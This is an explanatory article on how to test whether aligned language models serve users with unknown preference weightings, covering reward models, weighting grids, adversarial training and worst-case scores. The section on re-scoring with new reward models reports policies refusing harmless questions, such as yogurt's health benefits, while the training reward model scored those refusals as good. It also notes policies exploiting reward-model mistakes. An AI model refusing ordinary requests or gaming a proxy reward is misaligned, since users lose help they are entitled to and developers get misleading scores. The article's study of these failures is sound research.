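# Measuring how robust aligned language models are to unknown user preference weightings

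## Preference weightings and what it means to be robust to them

A language model may serve many users who mostly agree on which qualities make a response good but disagree on how much each quality matters. For example, two people may ask a chatbot which painkillers are safe to combine. One may want only the doses, while the other would rather the model held back and referred them to a pharmacist. Both care about helpfulness and harmlessness, but in different proportions. Researchers represent these proportions as a preference weighting, which is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each quality, that sum to one. Developers rarely know a user's weighting in advance. A model is robust to unknown preference weightings if it still does acceptably well for that user.

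The rewards in this subject come from training language models on human judgements, and the weightings come from multi-objective decision-making, a field that developed around problems such as running a reservoir, where irrigation competes with flood safety.

### From pairwise judgements to a reward

The raw material is a comparison. An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses, and marks the one she prefers. To get from a pile of such marks to a number that training can push upwards, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score r, and the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

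P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the standard training method, which is to compute the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each comparison and adjust the model until the average loss is small. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 0.6 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

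The developer then trains the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy (written π), to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In the compact form that *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses, the aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a reference model, usually the policy before this stage of training, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference. The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimized too strongly against it ends up exploiting its mistakes. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It was behind the success of ChatGPT, and Lambert now describes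 it as one component of a longer post-training process.

This recipe does not distinguish one kind of annotator from another. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a candid answer to some question and 40% prefer a guarded one. The loss is smallest when the candid answer scores about 0.41 higher (the logarithm of 0.6/0.4), and training then pushes the policy towards candour for everybody. The data would look the same if all the annotators preferred the candid answer but chose the guarded one by mistake 40% of the time.

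### Several objectives and one weighting

The usual remedy is to keep the qualities apart. An objective is one quality on which a response gets a score, and a developer can train a separate reward model for each. A response then has a reward vector r(x, y), with one entry per objective. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, set out the rest of the notation. Average each entry over prompts and over the policy's responses, and the result is a vector J(π) of expected rewards. A user's weighting **w** assigns a weight to each entry, and the weighted return is the sum

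J_w(π) = w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π) + … + w_M J_M(π)

for M objectives. The set of all possible weightings is the weight simplex. With two objectives it is just a line segment, and a single number w, the weight on helpfulness, fixes the whole weighting, since harmlessness gets 1 − w.

As an example, three imaginary policies have average rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness of A = (0.9, 0.2), B = (0.6, 0.6) and C = (0.2, 0.9). A is helpful but somewhat reckless, C is so cautious that it is of little use, and B is in between. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, their weighted returns are 0.2 + 0.7w for A, 0.6 for B at every weighting, and 0.9 − 0.7w for C.

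| Weight on helpfulness (w) | A | B | C | Best for this user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | C |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.76 | C |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.62 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.48 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.34 | A |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A |

A scores higher than B when 0.2 + 0.7w exceeds 0.6, which happens above w = 4/7 (about 0.57). C scores higher than B below w = 3/7 (about 0.43). So B is the best policy only between these two values, which is a seventh of the range.

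Outcomes do not necessarily change in proportion to weights. A user who goes from w = 0.6 to w = 0.9 still wants A, while one who goes from 0.42 to 0.44 switches from C to B and triples the helpfulness she gets. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason not to leave the weights to engineers, who would have to guess at the effect of any weights they picked in advance.

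The arbitrary zero of a reward model also matters here, because shifting it changes comparisons between users but not comparisons between policies for one user. Adding 0.5 to every harmlessness score raises every policy's return for a given user by the same 0.5(1 − w), so each user's best policy stays the same. But B's return, which was the same for all users, now falls from 1.1 to 0.6 as w rises.

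Some policies are not the best choice under any weighting. A policy D = (0.5, 0.5) scores lower than B on both objectives, so nobody who values either would choose it. Discarding all such policies leaves the Pareto front, the set of achievable trade-offs in which no objective can improve without loss on another. A, B and C are all on it. Measures such as hypervolume summarize a whole set of trade-offs in a single number.

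### Fixed and steerable policies

There are two ways to serve users with different weightings, and they call for different tests.

A fixed policy answers every user the same way, so it cannot be best for all of them. The test is whether it is acceptable to each. Policy B gives every user 0.6, while policy A gives 0.9 to a user who cares only about helpfulness and 0.2 to one who cares only about harmlessness. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to build a policy like B during text generation, without the user supplying a weighting. At each step, the algorithm finds the weighting under which the estimated value of continuing is lowest, then picks the best continuation for that weighting, with a penalty for straying from the reference model.

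A steerable policy receives or infers a weighting and adjusts its answers to match. The most direct method trains a separate model for each weighting. Another method uses less compute by training one expert model per objective and blending their parameters in the proportions the user wants. Lee and colleagues instead write the weighting into the prompt of a single model, in words such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train the model to maximise the weighted return for any weighting in the prompt. Their method took 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each weighting.

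Steering is one of several things people mean when they ask a model to respect disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap for what they call pluralistic alignment, distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, a steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts whichever perspective the user specifies, and a distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model can cover the positions (expand, expand with exemptions, change nothing), follow an instruction to put people with limited mobility first, or reproduce a 50/30/20 split of opinion, and success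 at one is no evidence of success at another. They add that a claim of pluralism is incomplete unless it specifies whose preferences count. In their example, two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that reverses the two groups' rates still matches the overall 50%.

Sorensen and colleagues' formal condition for steering between trade-offs is that, on each trade-off, the version of the model steered to it must score at least as well as the versions steered elsewhere. This condition is too weak on its own. If policy B had a steering setting with no effect, it would pass because all its versions would be identical. Their suggested benchmark score avoids this by adding up the return that each trade-off gets from the version steered to it. Over the weightings 0, 0.5 and 1, a policy that switches correctly between C, B and A totals 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.4. Policy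 B with the ineffective setting totals 1.8, and a policy that responds to the setting in reverse totals 1.0.

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) splits steering error into two parts that a single total would hide. Its requests name a target, such as a reading level and a length, instead of a weighting. Miscalibration is moving too far or not far enough in the direction the user asked for, and a side effect is movement in a direction she did not ask for. If she wants a text 0.4 easier to read and no shorter, and gets one that is 0.6 easier and 0.3 shorter, the miscalibration is 0.2 and the side effect is 0.3. Reinforcement learning reduced the overall error in that study, but side effects remained. The same split makes sense for weightings, because a model that becomes curt when a user asks for more caution has followed the instruction and still made her worse off.

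### What the developer may not know

So far only the weighting has been unknown, but it can be unknown in two different ways. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a transport planner who balances journey times against pollution while the price of pollution credits changes daily. The planner doesn't know the weights when computing the options, but does know them when choosing one. If a new railway line would spoil a view, however, nobody may ever be able to say what the view is worth. The survey explains that stating weights means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among real alternatives. Chatbot users seem closer to the second case. A person who could not say whether she is "80% harmless" might still choose easily between an answer from A and an answer from B. A person's weighting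 can also change, as in Hayes and colleagues' example of a commuter whose priorities are different on the day of an important meeting.

The list of objectives may be wrong as well. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, tried to recover the list from data. They took 18,319 English, single-turn comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and had GPT-4o propose reasons for each vote, which produced 4,469 distinct preferences. They then clustered these into categories and dropped any that appeared in under 1% of the data. The remaining 21 categories cover more than 89% of the preferences. Clarity appeared in 48% of the comparisons, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%. Harmlessness is not among the seven most common categories.

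This is encouraging in one way, since 21 is a manageable number. When 50 human raters looked at the votes, they picked "other reason(s)" only about 8% of the time. But the raters were guessing at strangers' motives from options that mostly came from GPT-4o's own list, and the 1% cut-off removes the rare concerns that a robustness test should cover. The list is also much longer than just helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose it includes conciseness, on which A, B and C score 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9. A user who weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally and cares about nothing else wants B. If she gives conciseness the same weight as the other two, B becomes the worst of the three for her, at 0.43 against 0.47 for A and 0.67 for C. A test that varies only the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness would miss this, however many weightings it covered.

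A more basic problem is that a weighted sum may not describe the user at all. Weighted sums suit goods with market prices, which trade at a fixed rate, but people often reason in thresholds instead. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this idea in a method that maximises one main reward and requires the others only to reach a minimum. Policy D shows what a weighted sum can miss. Without B, D = (0.5, 0.5) joins the Pareto front, since neither A nor C beats it on both objectives. Yet no weighting selects it, because even at w = 0.5, the most favourable case, D scores 0.5 while A and C score 0.55. A developer who searched every weighting would therefore never offer D to a user who insists on at least 0.5 for both objectives, even though she would choose it.

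A partial reply is that a policy that tosses a coin between A and C averages 0.55 on both objectives, which beats D. Hayes and colleagues point out that this works if the user judges by averages over many occasions, but fails if she judges each occasion by itself. The coin-tossing policy always gives the threshold user either a reckless answer or a useless one, so the average matters little for a medical question asked once.

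It is hard to say how common such users are. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the public about who should receive a donated kidney. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, count half of them as using thresholds or other non-linear rules. Kitch and Shah also prove that for some preferences in which a higher score on any criterion never hurts, a linear model does no better than random guessing, up to a constant factor. It can even get the relative importance of two criteria backwards. The problem looks milder in real data. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, their more flexible method cut the error in the estimated preference function by as much as 69% compared with linear regression, but that gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. Neither the kidney interviews nor the hotel ratings involve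 chatbot answers. A reasonable guess is that a weighted sum predicts most ratings tolerably and does worst for people who won't compromise on some criterion, whom a robustness test is supposed to protect. Some philosophers deny that values can be traded off at all. If they are right, benchmarks of this type do not apply, as Sorensen and colleagues concede.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) avoids objectives and weights altogether. It starts from the estimated probability that people prefer one response to another, and allows the true probabilities to differ from the estimates by up to a set distance. The trained policy has a guaranteed minimum win rate under every set of probabilities within that range, but the method doesn't identify which real users have preferences outside that range.

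### The four choices in a test

Anyone who tests a model for robustness has to choose the users or weightings, the prompts, the judge, and the rule that combines the scores. The users may be points on the weight simplex, recruited people, or programs that simulate people. The prompts matter because preferences vary by topic. In the Chatbot Arena data, Vodrahalli and colleagues found almost no demand for humour or engagement in computing questions but a good deal in the arts. If the prompts are all about spreadsheets, A and C may look equally harmless, and the tester would then miss a poor result for cautious users.

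The judge may be a set of reward models, whose outputs the tester weights and adds, or a person or language model that compares two responses directly. Direct comparison leads to the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's response to a named opponent's. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, write it as an average over prompts x, responses y from the model and responses y₀ from the opponent:

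win rate = E[P(judge prefers y to y₀ | x)]

They prove that win rate is, up to an increasing transformation, the only score that respects both the judge's preferences and how often prompts and responses actually occur. A win rate depends on both the opponent and the judge, so 60% against a weak model is not equivalent to 60% against a strong one.

Average reward and win rate are closely related if the Bradley-Terry model holds, since the reward gap is then the log-odds of winning. Real preferences may not fit the model. If people prefer one answer to a second 60% of the time, and the second to a third 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer the first to the third about 78% of the time, which may not be true of a mixed group of users. Even where the model does hold, the two scores can disagree. For example, a policy might beat its opponent by a reward of 0.5 on nine prompts in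 ten and lose by 6 on the tenth. Its average reward is 0.15 lower than the opponent's, yet it wins 56% of comparisons, because the win rate counts a disastrous answer as only one loss.

The rule for combining users' scores can change which policy ranks higher, even when the policies, users and weights stay the same. For example, three users might put weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on helpfulness. If policy A scores 0.55, 0.69 and 0.83 for these users and policy B scores 0.6 for each of them, A ranks higher on the average score, 0.69 to 0.6, but B ranks higher on the worst-served user's score, 0.6 to 0.55.

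## Which preferences a test covers

If a test finds that a model serves every user well, that finding holds only for the preferences tested. Policies A, B and C from the earlier example have average rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness of (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9). If a developer compares them at weights on helpfulness of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, either A or C wins each time, so B appears to be the best choice for no one. But B wins at a weight of 0.5, which this test skips.

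### Grids of weightings

For two objectives, Lee and colleagues test eleven weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. Steps this small become impractical as the number of objectives grows. They give 66 weightings for three objectives, 286 for four, and about 30 million for the 21 categories that Vodrahalli and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena votes. Lee and colleagues test their three-objective models at only 13 weightings, spread over the corners, edges and interior of the simplex.

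An even grid is also coarse where weights are small. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, give the example of a user with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. On a grid with steps of 0.1, the two nearest points are (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the weight on her second objective, and (1, 0), which drops it. Their own grid instead starts from a small minimum weight and makes each subsequent weight a fixed percentage larger than the one before. The algorithm then rescales every combination to sum to one.

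Equal changes in the weights don't guarantee equal changes in behaviour. Kim and colleagues steered Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using weighted quality and safety scores, and asked it whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The answer at equal weights was almost identical to the answer with all the weight on safety, while a weighting of about (0.70, 0.30) produced an answer different from both extremes. Testing only the two extremes and the midpoint would therefore have shown just two kinds of answer for three user weightings.

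### Random samples

The alternative to a grid is to draw weightings at random, usually from a Dirichlet distribution. It gives each weighting a density proportional to

w₁^(α₁−1) · w₂^(α₂−1) · … · w_M^(α_M−1)

If the concentration parameters α all equal 1, every weighting is equally likely. Values below 1 push the draws towards the corners, where users care about one objective and little else, and equal values above 1 pull them towards the centre.

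The choice can greatly change a score. A hypothetical steerable policy always gives each user whichever of A, B and C suits her best. The table shows its average weighted return under three Dirichlet distributions, each with the same concentration for both objectives.

| Concentration | Users with a weight below 0.1 on either objective | Users with both weights between 0.4 and 0.6 | Average return of the steerable policy |
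|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% | 0.775 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.729 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% | 0.645 |

Policy B alone averages 0.6 in every row, so steering adds 0.175 in the first row and 0.045 in the last, although the policies are the same throughout. If a paper reports an average return without the distribution it was taken over, readers cannot tell these cases apart.

When there are many objectives, sampling weightings uniformly produces very few users who care mainly about one of them. With 19 objectives, a uniform draw puts more than half the weight on a single objective only about once in 14,000 draws. Kim and colleagues built small sets of models from Qwen2.5-3B, choosing them to suit weightings over four of 19 objectives, and then tested the sets on weightings over all 19. The worst shortfall, compared with a model trained for the weighting in question, grew only moderately. This is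 encouraging for users with spread-out preferences, but it is weak evidence about a user whose main concern is one of the other 15 objectives, unless the tester deliberately adds such users.

### Training against the worst-served weightings

Training raises the same problem, because a steerable policy learns only from the weightings used in training. Most methods fix the distribution of these weightings in advance. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), for example, draws them from a Dirichlet distribution whose concentration the developer sets. According to Lee and colleagues, an earlier method worked best with a concentration of 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another.

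Lee and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by training LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, with concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 5. The centre-heavy setting of 5 worked best of the three for harmlessness against helpfulness but worst for humour against helpfulness, so a setting tuned on one pair may not suit another. On the humour pair, the setting of 5 made the trade-offs bunch together instead of spreading out as the weights changed. Corner-heavy sampling restored the spread.

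Their method, MAESTRO, changes the concentrations while the model trains, and each round has two steps. An adversary first draws eight weightings from the current Dirichlet distribution, and the model answers one prompt under each. The adversary then updates the concentration for each objective i:

α_i ← α_i · exp(−η g_i)

Here η is a step size, and g_i is the average, over the eight answers, of (R − b)(log w_i − E[log w_i]), where R is the answer's weighted return and b is the average return in the batch. If weightings that favour objective i gave below-average returns, g_i is negative, so α_i rises and later rounds contain more of those weightings. In the second step, the model trains on 64 prompts with weightings drawn from the updated distribution.

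The adversary scores each answer relative to the rest of the batch on each objective, because with raw rewards the objective with the largest numbers would dominate. It also adjusts a whole distribution over weightings, since picking only the worst weighting would train the model at a single point and shift abruptly whenever that point changed. This limits how precisely it can target weaknesses. With two objectives, a Dirichlet distribution has either a single hump or peaks at the ends, so it cannot focus on two separate weak spots in between.

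The argument for testing with an adversary is that a policy can improve on average while doing worse on the weightings that are already served worst. Suppose one policy's return is 0.1 higher than a rival's on 90% of weightings and 0.1 lower on the other 10%. Its average return is 0.08 higher. If the rival's returns were already lowest on that 10%, the policy's lowest return is 0.1 below the rival's.

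MAESTRO's results on BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful prompts, fit this argument. For harmlessness and helpfulness, its lowest return across the eleven weightings was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the next best of four rival methods. For humour and helpfulness, the figures were 1.08 and 0.67. Returns were higher when the weighting strongly favoured one quality than when it was nearly even, so the hard cases here were people who wanted both qualities. On a summarization task, however, MAESTRO came fourth of the five methods on the same measure. Lee and colleagues point out that the two objectives there, a good summary and a faithful one, barely conflict. The reward models for these objectives ranked pairs of answers the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness. When objectives conflict so little, changing the weights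 hardly changes which answer is best, so an adversary can do little by changing them.

All of these scores use the same objectives and reward models as the training. Lee and colleagues also took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only its prompt, which now gave weights for humour and helpfulness. Its answers covered four to five times the range that the starting model covered with the same prompts. The policy had therefore partly learned how to respond to weightings in general, although humour was the only new objective in this test.

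### The same answers under new scorers

Because a reward model is only a proxy, a policy trained on it may have learned its mistakes. One way to check is to re-score the same answers with different reward models. Lee and colleagues did this for every method, scoring harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that played no part in training. MAESTRO still scored highest, while the scores for Rewards-in-Context fell sharply on both datasets they tried. Rewards-in-Context writes target reward values into the prompt and trains the model to imitate answers that earned those values, which ties it closely to the original reward models. Even under those models, it had already given the worst-served users the lowest return.

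The exercise also exposed a fault in the original harmlessness model used in training. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which many questions are innocent, policies told to weight harmlessness heavily refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The original model rewarded these refusals, while the replacement penalized them. Under the original model, a cautious user who received a useless refusal would have been counted as well served. Lee and colleagues therefore treat BeaverTails, where refusing is often right, as the cleaner comparison.

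Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found a milder version of this gap in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*. Their version of Mistral-7B offered better trade-offs between helpfulness and length than a rival trained from the same starting point when their own reward model scored the answers. When GPT-4-turbo judged them, it was only competitive with that rival. They suggest that the reward model and GPT-4-turbo have different preferences.

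Testing with new scorers is a worthwhile but limited check, because they measure the same objectives and the test still represents each user as a weighting of those objectives.

### Users far from the training data

Wang and colleagues describe a user by a direction instead of a weighting. A direction is a list of numbers, possibly negative, whose squares sum to one. With two objectives, it is a point on a circle, and a single angle specifies it. If the objectives are helpfulness and length, the direction (0.8, −0.6) rewards helpful answers and penalizes long ones. A non-negative weighting can't penalize length unless brevity is one of the objectives.

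Multiplying all of a user's weights by the same positive number doesn't change which answer she prefers, so a direction without negative entries can be rescaled into a weighting that sums to 1. An angle of 10° corresponds to about 85% helpfulness and 15% verbosity, and 45° to half of each. Wang and colleagues trained only on angles from −45° to 0°, reasoning that helpful answers tend to be long anyway and need no extra reward for length. A user at 45° is far outside that range, though she would be in the middle of an eleven-point grid of weightings.

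*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines the preference coverage gap as all the preference directions that are not within some small distance of a training direction. Its remedy, Robust Preference Selection, needs no retraining. It picks five directions within 30° of the one the user wants, generates an answer for each, scores all five with a reward model under the user's own direction, and returns the best. The comparison method generates five answers at the user's own direction and picks the best in the same way, so both need the same amount of computation. Mao and colleagues prove that their method does better on average if neighbouring directions produce candidates that score higher under the user's own direction, but that condition has to be tested empirically.

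The test covered eight preference directions from 10° to 45° on three models with 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues' model was trained on preference directions, Zephyr learned from comparisons between answers, and Mistral-7B-Instruct learned by imitating example answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that Robust Preference Selection won on prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset.

| Model | 10°, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 45°, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 45°, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 45°, human raters |
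|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction-trained | 54.9% | 68.8% | 60.9% | 72.1% |
| Zephyr | 53.0% | 54.5% | 51.5% | 50.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.1% | 94.3% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

The first row is consistent with a coverage gap, since the advantage grows as users get further from the training range. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, the same model's win rate rose from 55.1% to 69.1%.

The third row has the largest numbers but supports the idea least, because Mistral-7B-Instruct never trained on directions, so an angle cannot measure how far a user is from its training data. On UltraFeedback, its win rate at 45° was only 52.4%. The 94% probably reflects something about how that model handles HelpSteer2 prompts. For example, it may respond poorly to the particular numbers in the 45° prompt, which prompts for neighbouring directions don't contain.

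A win rate here compares two ways of sampling from one model, so a user at 45° may get the better of two poor answers. The instructions gave the human raters the direction (0.7071, 0.7071) and asked which answer fitted it better, regardless of their own preferences. Their ratings are a useful check on whether the judge models applied an assigned preference sensibly, but they don't show what people who want long answers would choose.

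*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a simpler test of how fixed policies perform as preferences move away from the training mix. Its training labels came from an equal mix of two objectives, such as honesty and complexity, and the evaluation used seven mixes, ranging from only one objective to only the other. Readers can therefore look up the score at each distance from the equal mix. For honesty and complexity, two training methods designed to withstand such shifts clearly beat the standard method towards both ends of the range.

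### An objective that nobody listed

Varying the weights along a grid or around a circle changes how much users care about the listed objectives, but every user in the test still gives any unlisted objective a weight of zero. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a policy earns at least s for every weighting of the listed objectives, and a real user gives a share v of her weight to something else. Her return is then guaranteed to be only at least (1 − v)s, because the policy may score zero on the unlisted objective. For example, Policy B guarantees 0.6 on helpfulness and harmlessness. For a user who puts a third of her weight on conciseness, the guarantee drops to 0.4. If B earns exactly 0.6 on her weighting of the two listed objectives, her actual return could be anywhere from 0.4 to about 0.73, depending on B's conciseness score.

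The loss is smaller if the missing objective correlates with the listed ones. Kim and colleagues relied on this when they chose four of 19 objectives that overlapped little with each other, hoping that some combination of the four would approximate the rest. This can work for an objective that already has a reward model, because testers can measure its correlation with the others, but they can't do so for a concern that no one has thought to score.

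### Preferences that no weighting describes

Even with a complete list of objectives, some users make choices that no weighting can reproduce. The simplest case is a user who chooses policy D = (0.5, 0.5). Neither A nor C beats D on both objectives, but no weighted sum ranks D above both.

On a graph of the two rewards, D lies below the straight line from A to C, so whatever the weights, either A or C has a higher weighted sum than D. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, states the general rule that weighted sums find only the convex part of a Pareto front.

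Another rule, the Tchebycheff score, can select the rest. It starts from an ideal point, here (0.9, 0.9), multiplies each objective's shortfall from the ideal by its weight, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. At equal weights, A and C both have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.35, while D has 0.2. The rule picks D for any weight on helpfulness between 4/11 and 7/11, or about 0.36 and 0.64. However, the score has kinks where the largest weighted shortfall switches from one objective to another, and according to the survey, these make gradient-based training methods converge slowly.

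*Panacea* (2024) generalizes the reply that tossing a coin between A and C beats D on average. It proves that weighted sums recover the entire Pareto front if the set of achievable rewards is convex, which holds if a language model can represent any mixture of its policies. Lee and colleagues call this assumption an idealization for any single trained model. Like the coin-toss argument, the proof is also limited to averages and does not cover single answers.

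No weighting describes users with minimum requirements either, the kind of user *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* addresses. Suppose one of them wants the most helpful policy among those with harmlessness of at least 0.5. Offered A, B and C, she picks B, as does a user with equal weights, so this choice doesn't distinguish them. If we add a policy E = (0.85, 0.45), the equal-weights user switches to E, which scores 0.65 under equal weights, while the threshold user stays with B because E fails her requirement. No other weighting reproduces her choices, because B beats E only when the weight on helpfulness is below 0.375, and at any such weight C beats them both.

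The developer doesn't know the threshold either. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* suggests estimating it from GPT-4's judgements of which answers win, and refining it with human feedback where available. This produces one threshold for everybody, although people surely differ in what they find acceptable. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds also undermine Robust Preference Selection, because a slight change in direction can turn an acceptable answer into an unacceptable one.

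Some users have cyclic preferences. For example, a user might choose the more helpful of two answers unless the other is more harmless by over 0.3. Suppose three answers have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.45) and (0.5, 0.7). She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because the harmlessness gap is 0.25 each time. But she prefers the third to the first, because that gap is 0.5. Her rule is reasonable, but the Bradley-Terry model can't represent it, because no assignment of a single score to each answer produces a cycle. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) show in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* that this limit applies to any model in which a preference depends only on the difference between two scores. In such a model, the preference probabilities for two of the three pairs determine the probability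 for the remaining pair, at a value that rules out a cycle.

Pooled data can contain cycles even when every user ranks answers by a weighted sum, so these cycles are weaker evidence against weighted sums than they seem. Suppose three users each care about a different one of three objectives, and three answers score (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), (0.5, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.9). Each user's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. Wang and colleagues cite this effect, the Condorcet paradox, as a reason to give each user a separate preference vector instead of fitting one reward to everyone. Testing whether individuals choose in cycles requires repeated choices from the same person.

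### Why testers use weighted sums anyway

A weighting describes a user's preferences over M objectives with only M − 1 numbers, so a few comparisons from that user can narrow it down considerably. Estimating a rule with thresholds and exceptions takes more data from each user, and Kim and colleagues observe that even the data for estimating weights is costly to collect, can be noisy and may go out of date.

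With weighted sums, a developer can also bound returns at untested weightings. A fixed policy's return is linear in the weights, so its lowest value is always at a corner of the simplex, and checking the M corners covers every weighting. Steerable policies lack this property, but the best achievable return at a weighting halfway between two others is at most the average of the best returns at those two. Suppose training has shown that the best possible return is 0.9 at w = 0, from policy C, and 0.6 at w = 0.5, from policy B. Then no policy can score above 0.75 at w = 0.25. C scores 0.725 there, so a user at that weighting loses at most 0.025 by accepting C, and the developer knows this without training another model. Kim and colleagues used bounds of this sort to cover a grid of 14,911 weightings over four objectives with 11 or 12 training runs.

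The guarantee applies only to users whose preferences can be described as a weighted sum. For users with minimum requirements, a tester can use the same reward scores to calculate, for example, the share of answers with harmlessness below 0.5. The average can't replace this measurement, because a model with an average harmlessness of 0.6 could score 0.6 on every answer, or 0.3 on half of them and 0.9 on the rest.

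## Worst-case scores over all weightings

The worst-case score is the lowest weighted return that a policy gives anywhere on the weight simplex. A developer can use it to work out how badly a model might serve a user without knowing the user's weighting. If the score is 0.6, every user whose preferences fit a weighted sum of the listed objectives gets a return of at least 0.6.

### The worst weighting picks the worst objective

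Finding this score for a fixed policy takes no search. Let m be the policy's lowest average reward on any objective. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so

w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w_M J_M ≥ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_M) · m = m

A user who puts all her weight on the lowest-scoring objective gets exactly m. The minimum over the whole simplex is therefore the policy's score on its single worst objective:

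min over w of J_w(π) = min(J₁(π), …, J_M(π))

Policies A, B and C have average rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness of (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9), so their worst-case scores are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A developer who picks the policy with the highest worst-case score picks B. Decision theorists call this rule maximin, and axiomatic comparisons of such rules go back at least to Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951).

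The definition covers infinitely many weightings, but the score depends only on the M average rewards. It always corresponds to a user with extreme preferences. For example, A's 0.2 is the score for a user who values harmlessness and places no value on helpfulness.

The score also depends only on the worst objective. A policy with rewards of (0.6, 0.9) would tie with B at 0.6, although it is better for every user who gives harmlessness any weight. Such ties were common in *MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which ranks individual replies by their minimum score. It generates eight candidate replies at each turn of a conversation, scores each on two objectives, and trains the model to prefer the candidate with the highest minimum to the one with the lowest. It breaks ties by the sum of the two scores.

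### Moving the zero of a reward

Taking a minimum across objectives means comparing a helpfulness score with a harmlessness score, although each has an arbitrary zero. As explained earlier, adding 0.5 to every harmlessness reward changes no user's ranking of the policies. But it does change the worst-case scores:

| Policy | Worst-case score | Worst-case score after the shift | Maximum regret (before and after) |
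|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A now has the highest worst-case score, because the shift raised its weak harmlessness score while B's helpfulness stayed at 0.6. With a shift of 1 instead of 0.5, every harmlessness score would exceed every helpfulness score. Each policy's worst-case score would then be its helpfulness score, and the reckless policy A would win with 0.9.

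Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe in similar terms a central objection to maximin, that it depends only on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. They show that Milnor's axioms still single out maximin if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If the payoffs in one state are always below the rest, the axioms also allow ignoring that state. With objectives in place of states, this suggests checking whether the reward ranges overlap before computing a worst-case score. Overlap alone doesn't determine where to set the rewards' zero points, though, since A and B swapped places above while the ranges still overlapped.

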